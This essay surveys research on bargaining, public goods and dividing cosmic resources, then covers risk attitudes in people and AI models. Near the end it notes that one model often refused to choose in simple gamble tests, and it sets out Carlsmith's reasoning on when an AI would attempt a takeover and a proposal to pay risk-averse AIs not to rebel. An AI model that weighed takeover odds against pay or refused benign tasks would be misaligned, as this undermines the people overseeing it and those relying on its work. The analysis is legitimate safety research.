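A contract that needs only 90% of the signatures can take effect even if some people refuse, but then each person may refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. Forethought models a thousand people who can each pay $1 and who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on their private good. If the contract succeeds, each signer gets $9 worth of value for $1. In one equilibrium, each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. In another, nobody signs.

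Larger groups have more to gain, but each signature is less likely to be decisive. Suppose that 100 million people value the shared good at 0.001% of their private good, so that success would give each signer $900 worth of value for $1. Even if the contract has about an even chance of success, one signature has only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of deciding the result. Signing then has an expected benefit of about 12 cents and an expected cost of about 50 cents, so people sign less often and the contract almost always fails. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%, though solving the model's equation gives about 0.1%. If people value the shared good a hundred times more, at 0.1% of their private good, the contract succeeds 99% of the time.

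Variations on this contract do little to help. Some versions pay signers a small bonus if the contract fails, but people are tempted to free-ride because it might succeed. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to provide the matching money.

A more general obstacle is that people can stay out of any voluntary scheme. *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods* (Saijo and Yamato, 2010) gives an example with two people, who have 10 and 20 units of wealth. The scheme charges each of them according to how much they value the public good. If both join, they pay 5 and 6, so the first person has 5 units left and enjoys 11 units of the public good. If the first person stays out, the second still pays 6, so the first keeps all 10 units and enjoys 6 units of the public good, which they prefer. The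 second person would also rather stay out if the first joins. Saijo and Yamato prove that no scheme in a broad class can always make everyone want to join. For the kind of scheme in this example, the cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer as the group grows, and eventually disappear. The proof covers only some schemes in which people decide once, so a scheme with several rounds might do better.

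Advanced technology could also create a new way to free-ride. People who expected to be asked to help fund the shared good could alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about it. The organizers would then leave them out, and other people would still pay for the good. The organizers could discourage this by committing in advance to make the deal depend on everyone who had ever cared about the good. But people might try to alter their minds before the organizers made that commitment, so each side would race to act first. For these reasons, Forethought currently favours keeping one or a few governments with the power to tax people for shared goods.

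Free-riding might be less of a problem among agents who are too far apart to affect one another. In a large enough universe, many distant agents probably reason much as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs. Funding a good that these agents also value is then evidence that many of them are funding it too, so even a dictator on Earth might fund it. But this reasoning applies only to people who think such evidence should guide their choices, and they would also have to guess what the others value. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink as agents become less confident that partners with other values exist, and that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise.

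### Smaller groups with goods of their own

Subgroups can also be a problem on Earth, because people may have more in common with some of their neighbours than with humanity as a whole. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of copies of themselves at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01, and a unit of a universally shared good at 0.0001. Of the world's 10 billion people, 1 billion share this person's nationalism. If everyone pools one unit for the universal good, the nationalist gets 10 billion × 0.0001, or 1 million. If only the fellow nationalists pool, for the good of the nation, the nationalist gets 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million. If ten nations of this kind made up the whole world, they would divide it into ten territories, pool resources within each, and put nothing toward the universal good.

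A subgroup may even leave when the larger deal would be better for everyone. *The value of moral diversity* describes ten people from ten different nations. They value national glory 80% as much as copies of themselves, and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) 11% as much. None of them has a compatriot, so they do best by pooling their resources for hedonium, which is worth 1.1 to each. According to the essay, if there were twenty people, two from each nation, everyone would prefer to work with their compatriot on national glory.

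On these figures, however, each person would get only 1.6 from national glory if every pair chose it, compared with 2.2 if all twenty people funded hedonium. Each pair would be tempted to leave while the others stayed, because its members would each get 1.6 from national glory plus 1.98 from the hedonium that the other eighteen people paid for. This is free-riding by a group, and it may be harder to prevent, since two people can make a deal more easily than twenty.

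### Diminishing returns and fixed budgets

The jump from spending nothing to spending almost everything on the shared good depends on linear returns. Suppose instead that there are 100 people, each with a utility of √x + 0.1√g, where x is what the person spends privately and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The table shows how much of the world's resources goes to the shared good.

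| Who owns the resources | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One dictator | 1% |
| 100 people who don't coordinate | 0.01% |
| 100 people who coordinate | 50% |

The dictator has so much that further private spending adds little, so he is fairly willing to fund the shared good. If 100 people split the same resources, each has less, so private spending is worth more to them. Coordination more than offsets this by making the shared good a hundred times cheaper for each person. Forethought shows that the shared good gets the most funding from people who coordinate, less from a dictator, and the least from people who don't coordinate, whenever both kinds of spending have diminishing returns of this general form. Spreading power without a way to coordinate can therefore be worse for the shared good than leaving a dictator in charge.

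Spreading power can reduce spending on the shared good even when people coordinate. Suppose each person wants only one unit of private spending, and the world has 1,000 units of resources. A dictator spends 1 unit privately and the other 999 on the shared good. Now suppose 100 people own the resources equally, and each values a unit of the shared good at 0.005 units of private spending. If everyone contributes one unit, each person gains 0.5, half of what they would gain by spending that unit privately. They therefore satisfy their private wants first, which leaves 900 units for the shared good.

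Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. If everyone spends 10%, the shared good gets 10% in all three cases, so coordination changes nothing. This would happen if a person's choices were a Nash bargain between a selfish part and an altruistic part, each with utility equal to some power of what it spends. The exponents set the shares, as they do when two parties divide land. The altruistic part's utility depends only on what this person gives. In every case Forethought checked, coordination raised spending on the shared good or made no difference, but Forethought is unsure how general this is.

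### A single target

Without a deal, the owners in the million-galaxies example would have filled their galaxies with a million different people. Once they pool, every galaxy serves the same aim. If returns are linear and variety adds nothing to the shared good, the best use of one galaxy is the best use of all of them, so the owners would repeat it everywhere. A pooled world can therefore be as uniform as one ruled by a single optimizer, even though a million people agreed to it.

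Pooling can also constrain the outcome less than a hybrid does, because a hybrid has to score well by several standards. People who pool their resources judge the result only by the standard they share. If something bizarre scores highest by that standard, their other values won't count against it.

A world where agents pool resources for a shared good could still contain variety. The shared good might require variety, for example if everyone wanted many different kinds of flourishing beings to exist. Subgroups might pool resources for different goods, or agents might keep some resources for private aims because contributions to the shared good have diminishing returns.

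With linear returns, what people agree on also matters more than how selfish they are. Once the group is large enough, people who value the shared good at a thousandth of their private good will spend as much on it as people who value it at half. The shared good could be worthless or even harmful. Forethought mentions that people might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves when even private consumption would have been better. Humans might also agree to fill the galaxies with happy, human-like minds, although other kinds of minds might get more joy or fulfilment from the same resources.

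## When parties care about what happens in each other's territory

The galaxy owners who filled their galaxies with copies of themselves cared almost nothing about one another's copies. Under many moral views, what happens in other people's territory matters more. Someone who objects to the suffering of farm animals objects to it on other people's farms too, and presumably would in other people's galaxies. A plain division does nothing about suffering in the other party's territory, so the parties may do better with a division that puts conditions on how each uses its territory. The owners who each gave up 2% of their own value to improve their galaxy for the other made such a deal, and a similar calculation applies when one party's use of its territory is harmful.

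### Paying a neighbour to remove a harm

Suppose A and B each hold 100 units of land and have linear returns, so a unit used for a party's own ideal is worth 1 to that party. B's favourite design includes something A finds terrible, such as factory farms, and A loses 0.2 for each unit of B's territory used this way. If B uses all its land for this design, A gets 100 − 20 = 80, while B gets 100. B could remove the harm by switching to a design it values 5% less.

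B has no reason to do this for nothing, but A can give B land in exchange. If A hands over t units and B keeps all its land free of the harm, A gets 100 − t and B gets 0.95(100 + t). A gains if t is below 20 and B gains if t is above about 5.3, so any transfer between these limits leaves both better off. The Nash solution is halfway between them, at about 12.6 units, which gives A about 87 and B about 107.

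If the harm is more expensive to remove, B needs a larger payment, but A's limit stays the same.

| Cost of removal to B | Least B would accept | Most A would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 20 | B removes the harm |
| 10% | 11.1 | 20 | B removes the harm |
| 15% | 17.6 | 20 | B removes the harm |
| 20% | 25 | 20 | The harm stays |
| 25% | 33.3 | 20 | The harm stays |

The deal fails if B would lose more than about 17% by removing the harm. This threshold is slightly below A's loss of 20% because B must also keep the land it receives free of the harm.

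In this example B may do as it likes on its own land, so A has to compensate B for removing the harm. If the original division had forbidden harm to neighbours, B would have needed A's permission instead. A would want at least 17 units of land in return, and B would offer at most 5, so B would remove the harm without compensation. B's land is free of the harm under either rule, but forbidding harm leaves A with 100 instead of 87, and B with 95 instead of 107. The economist Ronald Coase is known for the point that if bargaining is easy, the parties will find the efficient use of the land whoever holds the right, though the right still affects who ends up better off.

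Tomasik imagines such bargains on a cosmic scale. Many factions might want to run learning programs that contain "suffering subroutines", parts of a computation that suffer. Negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, could treat these as a form of pollution and offer the other factions stars and planets in exchange for using algorithms that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. They could offer a lot, since they aren't trying to fill the cosmos with anything. If painless algorithms used up 5% of everyone else's resources, a group with just over 5% of all resources could compensate the others for using them everywhere by giving up all its land. Forethought is similarly hopeful that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, the minority who do could improve it considerably, as long as the improvements take few resources.

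A condition doesn't have to cover a whole territory. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want a law against it. The legislature lets the company use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Suppose that removing the harm would make B lose 5% of the value of 90 units of its land but 50% of the value of the other 10. With a condition that covers only the 90 units, A's loss falls from 20 to 2 and B loses 4.5. Extending the condition to the last 10 units would spare A the remaining loss of 2, but B would lose another 5.

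These bargains are harder when the harm affects many parties. If ten neighbours each lose 0.02 per unit of B's land, their total loss is still 0.2, but removing the harm is now a public good for them, and each may wait for the others to pay.

### Full control over one's own sphere

Now suppose that each party harms the other. A's favourite design also lowers B's utility by 0.2 per unit of A's territory, and A, like B, can remove the harm by giving up 5% of its own value. The table gives A's utility, then B's.

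| | B removes the harm | B keeps its favourite design |
|---|---|---|
| **A removes the harm** | 95 and 95 | 75 and 100 |
| **A keeps its favourite design** | 100 and 75 | 80 and 80 |

Whatever B does, A gets 5 more by keeping its favourite design, and the same is true for B. So if each fully controls its own territory, both end up with 80, although both would prefer 95. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and they could escape it by each giving up a little control, without transferring any land.

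In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule for making social choices can always respect both unanimous preferences and a minimal form of individual liberty. The liberty condition is only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. Sen based it on the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your house, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours would prefer white.

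His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once considered scandalous for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and would read it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, and would choose nobody. So Lewd reading beats nobody reading, which beats Prude reading. But both would rather have Prude read the book than Lewd, so each of the three outcomes loses to another.

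When parties divide a region or a universe, giving each full control of its own territory can therefore leave everyone worse off than necessary. This happens only if they care about each other's territory, and mild concern may not be enough. For example, if A and B each had to give up 25% to remove the harm, both would get 75 by removing it and 80 by leaving each other alone.

One reply to Sen is that people can trade their rights away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Both would sign willingly, so the contract would violate nobody's rights. The philosopher Allan Gibbard weakened Sen's requirement to allow for such contracts and argued that the weaker version is compatible with respecting unanimous preferences. A and B could likewise sign a contract to remove both harms, and each would get 95.

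*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) uses the idea of a contract to explain where the rights themselves come from. Even if all members of a community agree on a constitution, the rights in it can lead to a similar paradox. But if its writers chose well which actions to protect, such conflicts will be unlikely, and the losses will be small when they occur. This suggests that the parties to a division should agree on how to handle the most offensive uses of land when they draw the borders, and leave each other free to decide everything else.

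The contract reply is persuasive when the parties can enforce their contract, but A and B would each gain 5 by secretly going back to their favourite design. The contract's conditions therefore require each party to check on the other, which a plain division does not. Tomasik suggests two ways to make checking easier across great distances. Each galaxy could contain a balance of factions that keep one another in check locally, though this gives up separate galaxies for separate factions. Or the factions could agree on a single compromise design before anyone leaves and send it everywhere, which is a blend.

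Sen concluded instead that liberal values can conflict with satisfying unanimous preferences, and that liberty may depend less on rules than on people learning to respect each other's choices. This seems right for pink walls, but it is much less convincing for someone who believes that a neighbour's galaxy is full of suffering minds, because that person objects to the suffering rather than to the neighbour's taste.

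Voting on what happens in each territory could be worse than either contracts or full control. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. Suppose one of ten parties has a favourite use for its land that is worth 1 per unit to it and has no good substitute, and each of the other nine loses 0.02 per unit from that use. Together the nine lose 0.18 per unit, far too little for them to buy the tenth party out, but they could ban the use by nine votes to one.

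### Claims that cannot be divided

Some disputes are hard to settle with either borders or conditions. Two religions may claim the same holy site, for example, or two dynasties the same throne. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks when such claims would give rational states a reason to fight.

Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly, so both sides should be able to find a settlement they prefer to fighting. Powell (2006) calls their failure to do so the inefficiency puzzle of war. In Fearon's example, two sides must divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and that each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

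That conclusion assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Suppose instead that it is an indivisible holy site worth $100 to each side. Whichever side got nothing would rather fight for an expected $30, so neither would let the other have the site, even though a war would cost them $40 in total. If a war cost each side more than $50, even the side without the site would prefer peace.

Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, so the side that gives way on one can receive money or a concession on another. Princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where an issue has only two possible outcomes, the sides could take turns or draw lots.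 Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

In practice, states often find such settlements impossible. The immediate cause of the Franco-Prussian War was a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon supposes that nobody proposed having the candidates take turns as king, because that would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He concludes that the obstacle is usually domestic politics or something similar, not the nature of the issue. This may also be true of holy sites, where two religions could physically take turns using the same building, but their members might never accept it.

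Lotteries also give the loser a reason to back out, as with the random choice of weights for a merged AI. After a coin toss for the holy site, the losing side would again rather fight for $30. Fearon treats such incentives to break a deal as a separate cause of war, which he calls a commitment problem. Taking turns creates the same incentive, because the side holding the site can refuse to leave.

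### When each side hates the other's utopia

A reader of *Stratified Utopia*, which proposes giving Earth to everyday values and distant space to stranger ones, thought it avoided the hardest cases, where one person's ideal world is worse than nothing to another. One person might see the natural world as full of suffering, while another thinks life in an environment run entirely by AI would be torture for everyone in it. The reader thought these two people couldn't compromise.

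Such hatred makes dividing a region less valuable to both parties. Suppose a hectare of each party's ideal is worth 1 to that party and −k to the other. If they split a region evenly, each gets (1 − k)/2 of what it would get from a region devoted entirely to its own ideal. When k is 0.5, each gets 0.25. When k is 1, each gets nothing, and when k is 2, each gets −0.5, so both would prefer to leave the region empty. Tossing a coin for the whole region has the same expected value, so it doesn't help.

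Mutual hatred therefore makes a blend easier to justify. When the parties were indifferent to each other's ideals, a shared design had to be worth more than 0.5 to each of them to beat an even split. If k is 0.5, it only has to be worth more than 0.25, and if k is 1, any design that both like at all is better than the split. Malaria nets did so well for Jane's two moral theories because k was 1. But the reader's two people may not have a design they both like. Robot animals managed by AI would spare real animals from suffering, as one of them wants, but would also be part of the managed world that the other dreads.

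The essay's writer replied that people who see nature as full of suffering usually care about the total amount of it, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. They could agree to leave Earth wild in return for keeping wild ecosystems out of the rest of space. The writer admitted having no good answer for someone whose utility is −1 if there is any suffering on Earth and 0 otherwise, but thought such values were rare. The reader answered that Tomasik exists, and so do people who think nature has intrinsic value, so somebody loses in any future. That is true, but the loss could be tiny for someone who counts suffering by quantity and gets nearly all the galaxies they asked for. The trade fails if the nature lovers want wild ecosystems on distant planets too.

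A demand that something exist nowhere is harder to satisfy, because removing most of it achieves nothing. Suppose ten owners hold 10 units of land each, and each could remove a harm at a cost of 0.5. Party A loses 20 if any owner keeps the harm, however small the amount. Removing it everywhere would cost the owners 5 in total and be worth 20 to A, for a surplus of 15. But nine removals are worthless to A without the tenth, so every owner can hold out for most of that surplus. If A instead lost 0.2 for each unit of land with the harm, A could pay nine owners to remove it and accept a loss of 2 from the tenth. Even if all ten agree, anyone who later settles new land can bring the harm back and undo what A paid for.

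### How a small bad region can cancel a large good one

Forethought examines how well a future shaped by bargaining would do on different moral views if a small but meaningful fraction of its resources went to things that are bad on those views. These are executed threats, which are harms one party carries out because another refused to give in to extortion.

The answer depends on how a view weighs good things against bad ones, and on whether it counts them together. Suppose 99% of galaxies are good and 1% are bad, and the best possible future has a value of 1. For the views in the table that have limits, a single galaxy is enough to reach either limit.

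| How the view counts goods and bads | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| No limits, and one bad galaxy cancels one good one | 0.98 |
| No limits, and one bad galaxy cancels 100 good ones | −0.01 |
| Upper limit of 1, with equal amounts of good and bad cancelling first | 1 |
| Limits of 1 and −1, with goods and bads counted separately | 0 |
| Limits of 1 and −10, with goods and bads counted separately | −9 |

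In the third row, the bad galaxies cancel an equal number of good ones, leaving billions of good ones, far more than enough on this view. In the fourth row, the good galaxies reach their limit of 1 and the bad ones reach their limit of −1, so the total is zero, and adding more good galaxies can't raise it. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, bad galaxies keep lowering the total after the good ones have stopped raising it, and the future is probably worse than nothing.

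Forethought therefore expects a "mostly-great" future, one with more than half of the best feasible value, to be likely only on views like the one in the third row. Even on those views, it is likely only if bads do not weigh very heavily against goods. The first row looks just as promising, but it assumes that all the good galaxies serve one view. Forethought is uncertain how well such views would do, because rivals with linear returns may hold many of the galaxies. Bads could also dominate for a practical reason, if the same resources produce much more of something bad than of any good that could make up for it.

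Someone who counts goods and bads separately should be eager to trade for conditions on other people's territory. One good galaxy is enough to reach the upper limit, so they could offer all their other galaxies in return for keeping bad things out of everyone else's. Every galaxy they clean up counts if there is no lower limit, but if there is one, a partial success is worth almost nothing. If 1% of 20 billion galaxies are bad, cleaning up 99% of those 200 million would still leave 2 million, and one is enough to reach the lower limit. In practice, a lower limit is nearly the same as a demand that the bad thing exist nowhere, and it gives the last few owners the same power to hold out.

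Forethought is very unsure which of these views is correct, but most of them are sensitive to a small amount of something bad, so it thinks people should try hard to prevent it, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. It also recommends giving a small share of resources to views that are easily satisfied, which would take very little from everyone else. For the view in the fourth row, such a share would raise the value of the future from −1 to 0, and any further gain would depend on what the other parties did in their own territories.

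## Whether people and AI systems have linear or diminishing returns

Setting aside a small share of resources for easily satisfied views is only worthwhile if people hold such views. The plan to give the Milky Way to people with common-sense values and the other galaxies to utilitarians also depends on one side having little use for more resources. If everyone's returns are linear, the parties can still trade resources they value differently, agree on a hybrid good that serves both sets of values, or pool resources for a good they all value, but nobody will give up most of the universe for little in return.

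Nobody has yet had to decide how to use resources on the scale of a galaxy, so the evidence on whether returns are linear or diminishing at that scale comes from theoretical arguments, people's behaviour with ordinary sums of money, and experiments on current AI models.

### Why linear wants may come to dominate

People tend to meet their satiable wants first and spend the rest on the want whose returns diminish most slowly. In the earlier example of ten billion owners, people who don't coordinate spend their first $400 on basics and everything else on copies of themselves, their linear want.

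| Budget | Share spent on basics | Share spent on the linear want |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 60% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 96% |
| $1 million | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Forethought expects advanced AI to make the people who decide society's course millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. They could then spend nearly all their wealth on something they value linearly, even if they care about it only slightly. But this need not be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. The argument also assumes that people value something linearly. Suppose someone wants two things, and the value they get from each grows with spending raised to a power, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. They will spend almost all of a large budget on the first,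 but its returns still diminish.

A second argument, about moral views, starts from separability, the idea that the value of doing good here doesn't depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past. Let V(n) be the value of n equally happy people. If adding m people is worth the same however many already exist, then V(n + m) = V(n) + V(m), and any reasonably smooth function with this property is a straight line. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* cites a more general theorem, by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, that among views of population ethics satisfying some standard axioms, only those linear in population size, at a given level of wellbeing, are separable.

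If value were instead the square root of the population, a hundred new people would be worth 10 in an empty universe but only 0.5 in one that already held 10,000. You would have to know how many people live in other galaxies to judge the value of creating people here. Some people will accept this, such as someone who wants many different civilizations and may care less about a new one if a distant galaxy already has one like it. Separability also doesn't constrain people who mainly want a good life for themselves and their families.

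Even views that reject separability may be almost linear in practice. Suppose value is the square root of all the good in the universe, and a million units of good exist beyond our reach. Adding 100 units raises the total value by 0.05, and adding 200 raises it by 0.10, so the second hundred is worth almost as much as the first. *No Easy Eutopia* applies this reasoning to views on which the value of the whole universe has an upper limit. The universe is probably so large, and so likely to contain other civilizations, that humanity can change the total only slightly. The reasoning applies only to people who count good that they had no part in, which excludes someone who wants to own galaxies, because that person starts from zero however many galaxies other civilizations own.

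Finally, linear agents might end up with most of the resources. Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to avoid risky but rewarding strategies, such as trading safe resources near Earth for distant ones that aliens may already occupy. Altruists might also get richer by being patient. At a return of 5% a year, someone who reinvests all their returns multiplies their wealth by about 130 in a century, while someone who spends three fifths of their returns multiplies it by about 7.

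Taking risks is a less reliable way to get rich than saving. Suppose agents can repeatedly bet at even money on events with a 60% chance of happening. A linear agent stakes everything each time, because that maximizes expected wealth, while an agent with logarithmic utility stakes 20% of its wealth. If 1,000 agents of each kind start with 1 unit each and make ten independent bets, the linear agents' expected total is about 6,200 units and the others' is about 1,500. But about 994 of the linear agents will have lost everything. If the linear agents all bet on the same events instead, there is a 99.4% chance that they all lose everything. Saving is safer but slow, and Forethought notes that if people make the major decisions soon, patient values won't have time to become dominant. Patient agents can also have selfish or misguided aims.

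### Bounded views and ordinary wants

An unbounded linear view can require extreme gambles. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free, living on a restored Earth or elsewhere if they choose. Someone with a linear view would trade a guarantee of this world for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Even if the common-sense utopia were worth as much as one galaxy put to its best use, out of the 20 billion that are reachable, the gamble would have about 200,000 times its expected value.

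Moral views with an upper limit on value do not have strictly linear returns, but they are nearly linear in practice if the limit applies to the whole universe. A view has returns that diminish in practice only if it limits the value of the difference humanity makes, and the limit is low enough to approach with the resources within reach. *No Easy Eutopia* calls such views difference-making, and objects that they can prefer a prospect that is worse in an obvious sense.

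For example, suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of good, and a difference-making view counts our contribution as at most 10. One option adds 4 units for certain, so the total is equally likely to be 4 or 14. Another adds 15 if the rest contains 0 and destroys 5 if it contains 10, so the total is equally likely to be 15 or 5, which is plainly better. But on the difference-making view the first option is better, because its value is 4 and the second's is only 2.5, the average of 10 and −5.

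This is a good reason to doubt that such a view is correct, but a weaker reason to think that people won't hold it. Few people have a worked-out theory of value, and those who do are often unsure of it. Suppose someone gives equal credence to three views, one unbounded and two bounded, which value the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The average is 0.53, so that person would prefer the common-sense utopia to a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

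However, this average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this average, that discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of its previous value, which *No Easy Eutopia* considers absurd. The methods the paper finds more plausible give the unbounded view more influence.

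Forethought thinks that values on a cosmic scale are very unusual today. Most people want more of the things they like, but show no sign of wanting distant galaxies. Reflection or great wealth could change this. MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, thinks his own preferences would depend on whether humans, aliens and AIs would largely agree on values after reflection. He expects to care strongly about the cosmos if they would, and to have preferences closer to common sense if they wouldn't.

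### How people spend money

If returns diminish more slowly for people's altruistic wants than for their selfish ones, we would expect the very rich to give away most of what they have, but they don't. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold around $16 trillion in total, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. The giving figure is rough, based on an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022 and the fact that billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth.

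Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so Forethought guesses that giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. Reinvestment is hard to interpret because a billionaire who keeps accumulating wealth might value it linearly, plan to give it away later, or have run out of things to buy.

People also respond only weakly to how much good a donation does. Americans gave more than $480 billion to charity in 2021, about 2% of GDP, but very little of it went where it would do the most good per dollar, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023). Forethought observes that people who learn that some charities are far more effective than they had believed rarely start donating a much larger share of their income.

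Someone with a linear altruistic want should spend much less on themselves when they find a much more effective charity. Suppose their utility is the square root of what they spend on themselves plus m times what they give. To maximize it, they spend 1/(4m²) on themselves. If they find a charity that does ten times as much good per dollar, which multiplies m by ten, they should cut their own spending by a factor of 100, for example from $40,000 to $400. Hardly anyone does this. But many people give out of loyalty to a particular cause, so their donations may not measure how much they value the good that a dollar does.

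Fixed shares fit the earlier model of a person as a bargain between a selfish part and an altruistic part. Forethought notes that the shares are no longer fixed if the altruistic part has linear utility and the selfish part has logarithmic utility. If the selfish part's utility is ln(1 + x), that part gets 28% of a budget of 32 units, 13% of a budget of 7,900 and 7% of a budget of 15 million. Someone like this would become more generous as they got richer, but so slowly that it would be hard to notice over today's range of incomes.

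### How people judge compromises

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people judge a compromise by the sum of the benefits or by their product, as in the Nash solution. They asked adults in the United States, recruited online, to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. Depending on the scenario, the proposals cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or lengthened lives. In one scenario, they reduced the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

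| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. Moore and colleagues used 18 scenarios in which maximising the sum and maximising the product led to different choices. They collected 216 answers in each of four conditions, with 102 participants per condition. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts of areas, volumes or both.

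| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| Areas, which represent sums | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volumes, which represent products | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |

People preferred the proposal favoured by the product rule even when the chart made sums easier to see. The result without charts is less reliable, because those participants chose a proposal only 42% of the time even when the product and sum rules both favoured it. Participants also preferred the product rule to rules that subtract a penalty for inequality or are based only on the worst-off group.

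This result could equally be evidence of Nash bargaining or of diminishing returns, because ranking proposals by the product of the benefits is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. A participant who thinks the first $50 off a medical bill matters more than the next $50 could add up everyone's utility and still choose the third proposal. Either way, the participants did not treat each further dollar or day as equally valuable whoever received it. But they were judging modest benefits to other people, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would want for themselves in a bargain over galaxies.

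### What AI models choose

Carlsmith points out that the paperclip maximizer's linear returns are an additional assumption. An AI might instead get 99% of its possible utility from a very small amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. If such an AI were sure of getting the small amount, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99%. An AI with linear returns that was sure of 1% of all resources should attempt one at any chance above 1%, if failure would also leave it with nothing.

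Carlsmith accepts that the most resource-hungry part of an AI's values may eventually dominate how it uses resources. An AI of the 99% type that already owned the galaxies would still fill them with whatever provided the last 1%. How an agent uses its resources therefore doesn't show how much it would risk to get more, or how much it would demand in a bargain.

Researchers can test whether an AI model has linear or diminishing returns by offering it gambles. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) sets out to fit many kinds of utility function to language models' choices, including linear functions and several with diminishing returns. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and repeated each choice 50 times. They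 used the answers to estimate the sure amount that a model values as much as the gamble.

For OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, presumably because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens and a neutral model switches between 9 and 10. They think newer models are more likely to calculate the expected value, whatever the prize is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk-averse, and its estimate changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or one at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose.

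Some of these differences seem to be stable traits. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models on three tasks and found that, apart from Grok 4, their order from most to least cautious was almost the same across tasks.

But this doesn't show that newer models have linear returns to resources, because a model may have no use for tokens and treat the question as arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues also note that their method can't separate a dislike of risk from a lack of use for larger amounts, that it covers only even odds, and that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. The differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do suggest that greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to risk neutrality.

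### Training AIs to be satisfied with little

If developers can influence the shape of an AI's returns, they could try to make them diminish. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes this as a safeguard in case an AI turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. Developers would aim for a utility of

1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, and the first $400 is enough to reach 98% of that. Such an AI could still care about paperclips, but it would care very little about having more than a few hundred dollars' worth.

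Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. If its returns are linear, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. With the utility function above, rebellion has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their word, a promise of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 at about $394. Paid as a wage, that is roughly 10 cents a day. If the AI is much less risk-averse, with an exponent coefficient 10,000 times smaller, the required payment rises to about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be an affordable amount to pay a very capable AI.

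The deal fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to rebel successfully than to be paid, because even infinite wealth would give it a utility of only 1. An AI that is too risk-averse might also prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

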